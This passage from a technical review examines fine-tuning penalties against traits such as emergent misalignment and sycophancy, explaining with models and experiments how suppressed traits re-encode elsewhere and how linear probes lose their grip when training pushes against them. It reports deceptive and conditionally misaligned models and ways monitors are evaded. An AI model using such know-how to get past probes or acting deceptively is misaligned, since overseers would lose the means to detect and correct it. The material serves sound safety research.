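It is harder to tell how much of the benefit of fine-tuning survived. Both penalised models answered fewer graduate-level science questions correctly than the original models. Results on competition mathematics were mixed. On the 2024 problems, the larger model scored 10.8% without the penalty and 15.0% with it, while the smaller model's score fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Each mathematics test has only 30 problems, and scores varied by several points between attempts. Fine-tuning had brought little clear improvement in reasoning to begin with, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the penalty preserves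 such improvement.

The penalty may also have worked partly by preventing the larger model from learning its task. Every training example contained long, explicit reasoning before the answer, and harmful answers were concentrated in responses with this format. The penalty made such responses less harmful in the smaller model, but in the larger model it reduced how often they appeared.

These results also say little about emergent misalignment from harmful data, where the task loss and the penalty conflict more directly.

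### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

The penalty can also work when the training data contains nothing obvious for a developer to remove. Fel and colleagues studied the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage of OLMo 3's training, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The 7-billion-parameter model becomes more sycophantic at this stage, although a judge model labelled fewer than 1% of the training replies as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones.

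A likely explanation is that most preferred replies came from a 32-billion-parameter model and most rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one when tested directly. Training on the contrast may teach OLMo 3 whatever distinguishes the two models, including a tendency that hardly shows in any single reply.

Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking the model factual multiple-choice questions, telling it that it was wrong, and counting how often it changed its answer. To reduce sycophancy, they applied gradient × input to the preference margin, which DPO increases as the model comes to favour the preferred reply. The penalty discourages the model from using the sycophancy direction to tell the two replies apart.

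The ideal result would combine the low sycophancy of the model before DPO with the benchmark scores of the model after it. Lowering the learning rate is a useful baseline for any penalty. It gives a compromise, since a model that learns less from the data picks up less sycophancy and less of everything else. Filtering the data, changing the reward and inoculation prompting all did about as well as lowering the learning rate. Gradient × input came close to the ideal on an average of six benchmarks, and adding the sycophancy direction during training fell in between. A refitted probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly from the penalised model's activations, which fits the aim to restrict how the model uses a concept, not remove it.

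The method also worked on OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 32 billion, and a small sweep of λ from 0.1 to 1 was enough to set the penalty's strength for every model. The choice of formula mattered more than the strength. Other reliance penalties, including one that swaps the activation's component along v with that of another example, did not work here, although they had performed about as well as gradient × input on frozen image activations. Fel and colleagues suspect that these versions need examples in which the trait is visible. Success with one reliance penalty is not good evidence that the others will work.

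### Penalties without a target

A developer who has no trait direction can still penalise change in general. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. For probabilities p and q it equals Σ p log(p/q), and it is zero only when they are identical. Kaczér and colleagues added 0.1 times the divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions for each next token, computed on the training data itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets, with these results:

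| Training data | General misalignment, no penalty | General misalignment, KL | Narrow misbehaviour, no penalty | Narrow misbehaviour, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

KL regularisation removed at least 90% of the general misalignment in every case, about as much as BLOCK-EM. It also made answers more coherent, while a strong BLOCK-EM penalty made them less coherent. However, it reduced the narrow misbehaviour that the data taught by between 31% and 62%, compared with about 4% for BLOCK-EM. The two sets of experiments used different models, data and judges, and each row of the table comes from a single run. But in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, KL regularisation also interfered more with the narrow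 task for a similar reduction in misalignment.

Interference with harmless training is a more serious concern than the loss of some bad legal advice, which many developers would welcome. Kaczér and colleagues measured this interference with algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. The model solved 30% to 38% of them after ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the difficulty, but at most 1% after training with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer, accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often real tasks resemble the algebra problems, and a provider that applies the same penalty to every customer's data could not easily find this out in advance.

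They also tried LDIFS, which penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. It resembles the Safety-Direction Penalty but covers every direction in the activation space. It had almost no effect. After training on legal advice, general misalignment was 26.8% with LDIFS and 25.3% without it. Results on the narrow tasks and the algebra problems were also nearly the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty probably constrained very little at this strength. A stronger penalty might have reduced misalignment, but it would have restricted useful changes along with harmful ones.

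Penalties on the weights carry a different risk. L2 regularisation, or weight decay, shrinks every trainable weight by a small proportion after each update. L1 regularisation shrinks each one by a fixed amount instead, which sets small weights to zero. Both keep the fine-tuned model close to the original, which might limit side effects.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for one kind of side effect. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The student often comes to prefer the same animal, which is called subliminal learning. With 10,000 examples, students trained with a rank-256 LoRA adapter barely picked up the preference. With a well-tuned L1 or L2 penalty, these students acquired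 it about as strongly as students with an unpenalised rank-8 adapter, or more strongly. Lowering the rank, which also restricts how the weights can change, had a similar effect. With about 26,000 examples, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 adapter.

Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple changes to a model, and that a fondness for cats is a simpler way to fit the teacher's numbers than memorising them. Emergent misalignment might respond similarly, given the earlier evidence that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment on one subject. If so, weight decay could encourage the broad trait the developer is trying to avoid. This is a conjecture, because Feng and colleagues tested only simple preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters.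 For each setting, they also reported results at the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly, so the results show how much transfer is possible rather than how much a typical training run would produce.

Penalties on a model's outputs only partly avoid this problem. In DPO, the parameter β acts like the strength of a KL penalty. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues selected preference pairs that favoured a hidden liking for owls without mentioning it in the training prompts. The student models barely acquired the liking at β = 0.02, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 also comes from preference pairs that show little sign of it, so raising β to suppress it might make it worse.

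## Why training can satisfy a penalty and still learn the trait

As long as the training data reward the trait, gradient descent (which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss) keeps strengthening anything that produces the trait without raising the penalty. A model with only two coordinates can show how this works.

### A model with two coordinates

Suppose the fine-tuning data reward a trait signal of 1, where 0 means no trait. Two coordinates of the activation, a and b, can carry this signal. Later layers read a with a weight of 1 and b with a weight of 0.2, so the trait output is a + 0.2b. The developer has found only coordinate a, the model's usual way of expressing the trait, and penalises it with a strength of 10:

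loss = ½(1 − a − 0.2b)² + ½ · 10 · a²

The first term is the task loss and the second is the penalty. If r is the remaining error, 1 − a − 0.2b, gradient descent changes a at the rate r − 10a and b at the rate 0.2r. The penalty does not appear in the rate for b, so b grows as long as any error remains. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their Safety-Direction Penalty, which does not directly penalise movement at right angles to the safety direction.

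The table shows training from a = b = 0, with the reading weights fixed. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01, time 5 is step 500.

| Time | a | b | Trait output | Penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 2.58 | 0.56 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 4.19 | 0.85 | 0.001 |
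| 100 | 0.002 | 4.87 | 0.98 | 0.00003 |

Without the penalty, the trait output would reach 0.99 by time 5. A developer who stopped training then would see that the penalty had removed three-quarters of the trait, and might reasonably call it a success. If training continues, nearly all of the trait returns by time 100, now through b.

Over the same period, the penalty term falls almost to zero. As b supplies more of the signal, less error remains to push a up, so the penalty brings a back down. In this model, the penalty term is lowest when the trait is strongest, so a low value doesn't show that the trait is absent.

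A stronger penalty would make little difference in the long run. At any strength, the loss is lowest at a = 0 and b = 5, where both terms are zero. An infinitely strong penalty would hold a at zero throughout. This would lower the trait output at time 5 from 0.24 to 0.18, but the output would still reach 0.98 by time 100.

The speed depends mainly on how strongly later layers read b. The reading weight affects both how fast b grows and how much each unit of b adds to the output. With a reading weight of 0.2, the gap between the output and its target therefore closes at a rate of about 0.2², or 0.04, per unit of time. With a weight of 0.02, the same process would take about 100 times as long. A real model could also learn to read b more strongly, which would speed up the process.

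### The gradient after a direction has gone

Fel and colleagues analyse a more general case, in which the model can learn both to write a concept into its activations and to read it from them. They delete the concept's direction by projection, which has the same effect as an infinitely strong penalty on activations along that direction.

Their model takes an input x that combines several core features, which the model should use, with one unwanted concept, u. A matrix W turns the input into an activation, z = Wx. The projection P deletes the direction that carries u, leaving h = Pz, and a reading vector w produces the output, w·h. The error on each example, δ, is the output minus the target.

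Before the deletion, the model has finished training. Its error is uncorrelated with every input feature, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

The deletion removes the concept u from the output. Suppose u has a variance of 1 and is independent of the core features, and the best linear prediction gives it a coefficient of β. The error δ on each example now includes −βu, so δu averages −β over the data, which means the error has become correlated with the concept.

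To change W, this error signal has to pass back through P, which removes any part of it along the deleted direction, so that component of W gets no gradient. The old encoding of u stays unchanged in z, although it no longer reaches the layer above.

The other directions do get a gradient. If W_u is the column of W that writes the concept into the activation, then

rate of change of W_u = −(Pw) × (average of δu)

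Pw is the part of the reading vector that remains after the deletion. Just after the deletion, the right-hand side equals β·Pw, so a new encoding of the concept starts to grow along Pw. How fast it grows depends on the correlation between the remaining error and the concept.

Because W_u does not appear on the right-hand side, a new encoding grows at full speed from the first step, even if the deletion was perfect. If W_u did appear, the encoding would have to start from almost nothing and grow slowly at first. A step of size η restores η‖Pw‖²β of the model's reliance on the concept. In the two-coordinate example, the surviving reading weight is 0.2 and β is 1, which gives the same rate of 0.04.

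The formula also predicts that the concept will reappear along Pw, the direction the model already uses to read the core features. Deleting that direction will therefore remove some of the core features too. Fel and colleagues saw this in a small network that could reach an accuracy of 0.61 without the concept. When they let it rebuild the concept and then deleted the new direction, accuracy fell to between 0.42 and 0.56. With longer training, the concept and the core features overlapped less, and a new deletion reduced accuracy less.

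If training continues to convergence, the linear model returns to its original reliance on the concept. Stopping early can avoid some of this, but only if the core features partly predict the concept. In a simplified case from Fel and colleagues, a combination of core features has a correlation of 0.95 with the concept. After the deletion, the model makes up for the missing concept partly by rebuilding it and partly by relying more on this combination. At the best stopping point, about 2% of the extra loss caused by the deletion remains, and reliance on the concept is at 53% of its original level, which may still be too much for a harmful trait. If the concept were unrelated to the core features, recovering that much of the loss would bring reliance back to about 85%.

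Language models have many more layers than this, and each block of layers adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that passes up through the network. Fel and colleagues show that every block below the deletion receives the same push to write the concept back along Pw. Only the output matrix of the last block before the deletion has a component that stays exactly frozen. Blocks above the deletion can write into the deleted direction again because the projection acts at only one point. Attention can also bring the concept in from other tokens.

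Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* draws a general principle from this kind of behaviour: don't fight gradient descent. The essay argues that if the data require a concept, deleting its direction from the gradient will eventually fail because the model will find another way to express the concept. One of Nadaf's experiments supports this. Removing the persona subspace from the weight gradients left the rate of misaligned answers at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. However, projecting the same subspace out of the activations did prevent misalignment for the length of the run.

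### Re-encoding, erasure and nonlinear encoding

Moving to a new direction is only one of the ways in which a concept can disappear from the direction a developer is watching. Fel and colleagues describe three outcomes, which differ in what a new probe, trained on the activations after fine-tuning, can still read at the same layer:

| Outcome | What happens to the concept | What can still read it |
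|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | It moves to a different direction | A new linear probe |
| Erasure | The layer stops carrying it | Nothing at that layer |
| Nonlinear encoding | It moves into the relations between coordinates | Only a nonlinear probe |

Re-encoding happens in both linear models above. It also happened in Fel and colleagues' bird classifier when they penalised the original background direction and never updated it. The classifier relied less on that direction, while the difference of means between land and water backgrounds rotated away from it.

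They also checked whether the new direction overlaps with useful features, as the theory predicts. In another image model, they deleted all linearly readable information about the background and updated the deletion at every step. The cosine similarity between the background direction and the direction for the type of bird rose from 0.14 to 0.44. Such overlap is common in these experiments but not inevitable. In the sycophancy experiment on OLMo 3, the new part of the sycophancy direction had a similarity of less than 0.05 with the direction that separated preferred replies from rejected ones.

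The projection argument does not predict erasure, such as the merging of land and water backgrounds under the gradient × input penalty. Erasure can also be incomplete. In one set of runs, the AUROC of new probes for the background fell from 0.98 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a good deal of information remained.

### How a concept can survive without a direction

With nonlinear encoding, the concept remains in the activations, but no single direction represents it. Suppose the concept u and a harmless feature c are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. One coordinate of the activation stores c, and another stores the product uc.

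The two coordinates, c and uc, both average zero whether u is +1 or −1, so the difference of means for u is zero and a linear probe can do no better than guess. But the coordinates are equal when u is +1 and opposite when u is −1, so a later layer can recover the concept by multiplying them, since c × uc = u. The information is in the second-order statistics, meaning how the coordinates vary together.

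Ordinary network components produce such products without any special training. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(c + u), where c is always larger in magnitude than u. The unit passes u on in full when c is positive and blocks it when c is negative. On average it passes on half of u, the part that a linear probe can read and a projection can delete. The remainder is +½u when c is positive and −½u when c is negative, so it depends on the product of u and the sign of c.

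Fel and colleagues found this code even in a network they had not trained. After they deleted the linear part, a nonlinear probe still explained 94% to 95% of the concept's variance.

To test whether training would use the code, they built a small network with one ReLU block below the deletion and one above it. The best possible accuracy on the network's task was 0.79 with the concept. They trained the network normally for 10,000 steps, then deleted the concept's direction and trained for another 6,000.

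When they kept the deleted direction fixed, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the concept within 100 steps and returned to an accuracy of 0.79. They also tried updating the deleted direction every 20 steps, as a developer who noticed the new encoding probably would. For a few hundred steps, accuracy just after each new deletion stayed close to 0.61, the level possible without the concept, but by step 800 it had returned to about 0.79 in all five runs. The network was then using the concept as much as before, in a form that linear deletion could not remove. Just before each update, a linear probe could explain only 12% to 27% of the concept's variance, whereas a nonlinear probe could explain 95% to 96%.

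The nonlinear code developed more slowly because it needs a decoder. The layers above already read Pw, so a new linear encoding lowers the loss immediately. A product code lowers the loss only after a later layer learns to decode it, and learning a decoder helps little while the code is weak. When Fel and colleagues removed the upper ReLU block, leaving only a linear reader, the network never learned to use the code. Accuracy fell to chance because each deletion also removed part of the core features.

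It is unclear how often a developer can update the direction without this happening. A separate experiment, with one run per setting, produced the nonlinear code when updates came every 10 steps or fewer, but a linear encoding at 20 steps or more. The five-run experiment produced the nonlinear code at 20 steps, so the threshold evidently depends on the network's details.

The same pattern appeared in DINOv2, a much larger image model, when Fel and colleagues deleted all linearly readable information about the background at its ninth layer. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers, which suggests that the layers in between had converted this information back into a linear direction.

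We have less reason to expect a typical trait penalty to cause nonlinear encoding in a language model. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers, nonlinear probes improved on new linear probes by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without a penalty on harm. Nonlinear encoding has so far appeared mainly where researchers kept deleting every linear trace of a concept, which puts far more pressure on the model than a penalty on one fixed direction.

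### What the linear model leaves out

Apart from nonlinear codes, another difference between the linear analysis and fine-tuning with a trait penalty is the starting model. The analysis deletes a concept the model already uses, whereas a developer usually penalises a trait the model does not yet show. This probably matters little for the main result, because if the training data reward the trait, the error is correlated with it from the first step and the same gradient appears.

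Whether the trait varies between examples may matter more. In the linear model, u is a feature of the input that does vary, like the background of a photograph. In a dataset made up entirely of bad advice, every response shows the trait, so the trait is closer to a constant. Later layers can learn to add a constant without any information from the penalised layer, so a trait could bypass a single-layer penalty even if erasure at that layer were complete.

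Fel and colleagues also assume that the concept starts with its own direction, separate from those of the core features. They note that a two-layer linear network trained from scratch would not normally develop one, so the assumption stands in for the effects of pretraining. In a pretrained language model, several directions may already encode versions of the same trait, and later layers may already be able to use them. Rerouting would then be faster than in a model that has to build a new encoding.

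The location of a new encoding may also be harder to predict. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives an exact account of how concept directions form in linear networks, where they depend on both the inputs and the targets. In ReLU networks, these directions depend less on the targets and more on the inputs. The training error may therefore predict where a concept will reappear in a real model less accurately than the formula for W_u suggests.

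### When rerouting should not happen

According to that formula, a new encoding stops growing if nothing reads the remaining directions or if the error no longer correlates with the concept.

In the two-coordinate model, the trait stays small if a is the only usable direction. When later layers ignore b, its reading weight is zero and b never grows. Coordinate a settles at 1/11, where the task loss and the penalty balance, and the trait output stays at about 0.09 however long training lasts. Penalising b as strongly as a has almost the same effect. In a real model, though, a developer can't easily check that a penalty covers every usable direction. Misalignment returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs, which suggests that their latents did not cover them all.

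The other possibility is that the loss no longer rewards the trait, because the model can fit the data in a harmless way. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the two-coordinate model. This coordinate can fit the data without producing the trait, and the penalty does not cover it. If later layers give it a weight of 1, the new coordinate removes most of the error before b has grown much, and the final trait output is only about 0.04. If they give it a weight of 0.2, the same as b, the two coordinates grow equally and the trait output ends at 0.5.

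Whether the penalty prevents the trait depends on whether the harmless solution is easier to learn than the unpenalised route to the trait. The prospects are fairly poor for emergent misalignment, because general misalignment seems to take a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment. They are better when the trait is only a side effect, as in Zhu and colleagues' reasoning experiments.

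The sycophancy experiment may be another such case. The sycophancy direction shifted a little early in training and then settled, still mostly along its original direction. This may be because OLMo 3 could learn to favour the preferred replies for reasons other than sycophancy, which left little error for a new encoding of sycophancy to reduce.

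## Testing whether a penalised trait has gone or moved

The simplest test of a penalty is to keep training after it seems to have worked. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did this with BLOCK-EM, using the same 20 latents and bad financial advice as in their shorter runs. Their usual learning rate fell to zero over a single epoch, so for the longer runs they used a constant rate of half its starting value, which kept the total size of the updates in the first epoch about the same. Misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of the model's answers to the held-out prompts were misaligned after two epochs, compared with 40% after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning.

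The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed this. The same happens in the previous section's two-coordinate model when the trait returns through the unpenalised coordinate. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the 20 latents stayed suppressed and that something else caused the misalignment.

The evidence for this is a little weaker than it looks, because the penalty covers only the responses in the training data. A penalty near zero shows that the latents did not rise much while the model processed bad financial advice, but they could still have risen while it wrote its own answers to other questions. The penalty also counts only changes from the original model, so any latents that bad advice already activates in that model can stay just as active without being penalised. A developer can check for both problems by recording the latents while each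 model writes its own answers to the evaluation prompts.

### Where the returning misalignment comes from

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for why the model was misaligned despite the penalty, more than one of which could be true. The latents may have drifted, so that one that once represented malicious characters came to represent something else. The model may have learned to represent misalignment along other directions at layer 20, which the 20 latents don't cover. Or the later layers may have learned to produce misalignment from activations that still looked normal at layer 20. The penalty can't prevent this last change, because its gradient reaches only the layers up to 20.

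To look for drift, Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked how accurately the sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations at layer 20. The reconstructions stayed accurate throughout training, which makes a large change in the activations unlikely. But this tests the autoencoder as a whole, and a few latents could change meaning without making the reconstructions noticeably worse. The researchers describe it as a light check and rely partly on earlier evidence that latents often keep their function when a base model becomes a chat model.

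They tested the later layers more directly by repeating the long runs with layers 21 to 32 frozen, and misalignment still returned. Misalignment can therefore return without changes in those layers, although such changes may contribute when the layers are not frozen.

They then used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those of another model to find out which ones cause a behaviour. They ran the original model and the model with 32% misalignment on the same text, and copied activations from the original into the misaligned one. In one experiment, they replaced only the activations for the prompt, one layer at a time, and let the model write its answer without further patching. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later layer. In the other experiment, they replaced the layer-20 activation of every token in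 the answer as the model generated it. Misalignment fell to 0%, no answers were incoherent, and the refusal rate was 2%.

In this second experiment, the misalignment disappeared even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. Those layers evidently depend on a signal that is already present at layer 20. But the patch replaces the whole activation, so it can't show which direction carries the signal. It would remove the misalignment whether drifted latents or new ones carried it. The patch might also work on a model trained without any penalty, so testing it there would be a useful comparison.

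Finally, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their three-stage search for latents, comparing the original model with the one in which misalignment had returned. The best 20 latents from this search had an average steering score of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. So layer 20 contains other latents that can affect misalignment. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised both sets together in another long run, misalignment stayed lower than when they penalised only the original set.

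The steering score is hard to interpret here because it adds the misalignment a latent induces in the original model to the misalignment it removes from the misaligned one. Only the second effect shows what the retrained model depends on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also reused the old latents' scores from the first search, so the comparison doesn't show how well those latents would steer the retrained model. It would be much stronger evidence that the misalignment had moved if steering the retrained model against the old latents no longer reduced its misalignment, but steering against the new ones did.

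Together, these tests support a fairly firm conclusion that the misalignment arises at or before layer 20, in a form that the penalty doesn't detect. New directions at that layer are the most likely form, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu argue, but the evidence for this is weaker. Drifted latents would fit most of the same results, and so would latents that rise only on text outside the training data. The patching experiments and the new search also used just one checkpoint of one model.

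The right fix depends on the explanation. A developer would refit the autoencoder if the latents had drifted, penalise more latents if the model was using new directions, and apply the penalty to a wider range of text if the old latents were rising on text the penalty didn't cover.

### Following a direction during training

A developer can see a difference-of-means direction move by recomputing it during training. Fel and colleagues did this in their bird classifier, which used DINOv2 with every layer trainable. They placed each of 64 birds on both kinds of background, took the difference between the two activations, and averaged these differences to find the background direction. Each pair shows the same bird, so the species can't affect the result.

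Fel and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose, even though the direction rotated away from the fixed penalty. In a run without a penalty, the direction barely moved and accuracy stayed near chance. Fine-tuning can shift a direction for reasons unrelated to a penalty, but this comparison shows that the penalty caused the movement here.

The rise in accuracy shows that a penalty can help even while the model re-encodes the concept. If the direction moves, some of the benefit may be lost, and the developer still has to measure behaviour to find out how much.

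You also can't tell from the angle between the old and new directions whether an old probe still works. In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to give less harmful answers, using a reward from a frozen copy of the model. The difference of means for harmfulness rotated by about 50°, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. A probe and a difference of means are different directions, so the probe can keep working after the difference of means has rotated a long way.

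### Five levels of monitoring

A more informative test is to try a series of monitors, each allowed to differ more from the original probe. Fel and colleagues define five levels:

| Level | Monitor | What may change | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | Nothing | The old direction still carries the concept |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The direction | Some direction at this layer carries the concept |
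| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the type of probe | The layer contains the concept, perhaps in a nonlinear code |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The layer as well | The model carries the concept elsewhere |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the text | Everything | The concept is detectable in the text |

A developer can work down the table until a monitor succeeds. A first success at level 2 suggests re-encoding, and a first success at level 3 suggests nonlinear encoding. Failure at all three of the first levels suggests erasure, although a more powerful probe might still find the concept. Success at level 5 gives no evidence about the tested model's activations, because the other model uses only the text.

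In the sycophancy experiment on OLMo 3, the AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while that of a new linear probe was still perfect, which suggests a small amount of re-encoding. The change was much larger when Fel and colleagues trained models directly against a harmfulness probe, with gradients passing through the activations the probe read. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, but new linear probes reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, a new linear probe still worked, but the original scored 0.30, which means it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

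The training loss used a probe at layer 19, but the gradient also changed earlier layers, so the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. Moving the old monitor to another layer would therefore not have solved the problem. A developer who checks another layer should fit a new probe there.

The AUROC can also stay high when a monitor has stopped working. It measures only whether harmful examples tend to score higher than harmless ones, but a monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose harmful answers score 2, harmless answers score −2 and the threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 3, the harmful answers score −1 and the harmless ones −5. The AUROC is still 1 because the ranking hasn't changed, but the monitor no longer flags anything.

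*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in a version of Llama 3 8B whose ability to refuse had been largely removed. In the first five steps of training against a fixed probe, the activations for harmful and harmless completions both moved towards the safe side of the probe's threshold. The two groups remained separable, but harmful completions crossed the threshold. Developers should therefore measure the old probe's error rate at its old threshold as well as its AUROC.

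### What a refitted probe can and cannot show

A refitted probe may succeed on a model that doesn't have the trait, since even a well-behaved model has to recognise harmful text to refuse it. The probe's result is useful mainly when compared with its results on the original model and on one fine-tuned on the same data without the penalty. Even then, the developer needs steering or patching to find out whether the concept it detects affects the model's answers.

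Refitting can also change what the probe measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a game in which the model learns a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. If a researcher trains a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies, the probe may learn to read the answer the model should give instead, because the two are always the same in those conversations. With a rival, they are opposites, so such a probe will score below chance as a detector of the truth, even if the truth is still easy to read.

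Jayabahu kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and changed only the system prompt, which told the model to deceive rivals. In conversations with rivals, a probe refitted under one of these prompts had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth, while a probe trained under a different prompt and then frozen scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies, so the usual validation test would not have revealed the difference. Across 14 prompts, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe scored at least 0.875.

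The remedy is to fit the probe on examples that separate the two possible meanings. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, probes fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006, while probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000. This shows that the truth was still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the meanings, because the second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples.

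The same confusion could easily arise in tests of a trait penalty. If every harmful answer in the probe's training set is about finance and every harmless one is about something else, the probe may detect finance rather than harm. The training set should also include sound financial advice and harmful answers on other subjects. Harmful and harmless answers should be similar in length and style, and the test set should contain combinations of subject and behaviour absent from the training set.

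### Prompts that resemble the training data

Behavioural tests have a similar weakness, because a model may behave well on the chosen prompts and badly on others. The general prompts that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used are the right way to test for broad misalignment, but they could miss misalignment that appears only on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found such misalignment after three other defences: mixing good examples into the training data, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

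They then asked the same questions, which had nothing to do with programming, with a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. When only 20% of the training data was insecure code, the misalignment rate under this prompt was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. A developer who asked only the standard version of the questions would have concluded that the good data had prevented almost all of the misalignment.

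The subject of a question can also act as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. A question about making money quickly produced no misaligned answers, but 4.3% were misaligned when the question referred to the maritime industry.

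These results also qualify the early finding that training on insecure code does not cause emergent misalignment when the user requests the code for educational reasons. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they gave the questions a similar educational framing, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero with the same framing, so the framing alone did not cause the increase. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%.

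Developers may find it hard to guess which cues will bring out the trait. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on a dataset of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. During training, the system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without a system prompt, models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models rarely or never did. With the training prompt, these inoculated models did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The test prompts should therefore include the exact system prompt from training, variations on it and instructions with the opposite meaning.

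The remaining misalignment can also be rare. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 good examples. Its misalignment rate under the Python prompt was then 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the prompt. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, so about three answers per model were misaligned. A test with a few dozen answers would probably find none.

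None of these experiments used a trait penalty, so it is unclear how often penalised models have the same problem. There is some reason to expect them to do better, because a trait penalty acts directly on the harmful examples, where the cues are present, while good examples mostly teach a model how to behave outside the harmful part of the data. But if the model learns the trait in a form that the penalty does not measure, nothing prevents it from using that form only when the cues appear.

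For a penalty like BLOCK-EM, the test also needs careful scoring, because a bad answer to a financial question may only show that the model has learned the narrow task. Other misbehaviour when the prompt mentions finance, such as praising a dictator or suggesting violence, would be stronger evidence. The same prompts should go to the original model and to the model trained without the penalty.

### How easily the trait comes back

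A model that behaves well on all these prompts may still be close to misbehaving. Nadaf measures how close with a dose test, which adds increasing amounts of a trait direction to the model's activations and records how much it takes to bring the trait out. The test is meant to show whether an intervention has removed the trait or only suppressed it. If the trait is gone, the model should need a larger dose and respond less to each increase.

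Nadaf used the test on an edit to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The edit started from the persona subspace and tried to stop the model from writing into it. In each layer, two matrices produce the outputs that the model adds to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block that follows. Nadaf edited both matrices in layers 18, 24 and 30. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, each matrix W became

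(I − UUᵀ)W

This removes the part of the matrix's output that lies in the subspace. Nadaf made the edit to the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning.

The test used 75 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned continuation. For each prompt, Nadaf measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the misaligned continuation minus that of the aligned one. Nadaf then added the main persona direction at the same three layers, in doses from 0 to 0.30, scaled to the usual size of the activations at each layer. The onset was the smallest dose that raised the average margin by more than 4. A rise of 4 multiplies the probability of the misaligned continuation, relative to the aligned one, by about 55.

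| Model | Direction added | Onset dose | Rise in margin per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona direction | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | Persona direction | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | Random direction | Not reached | 1.1 |

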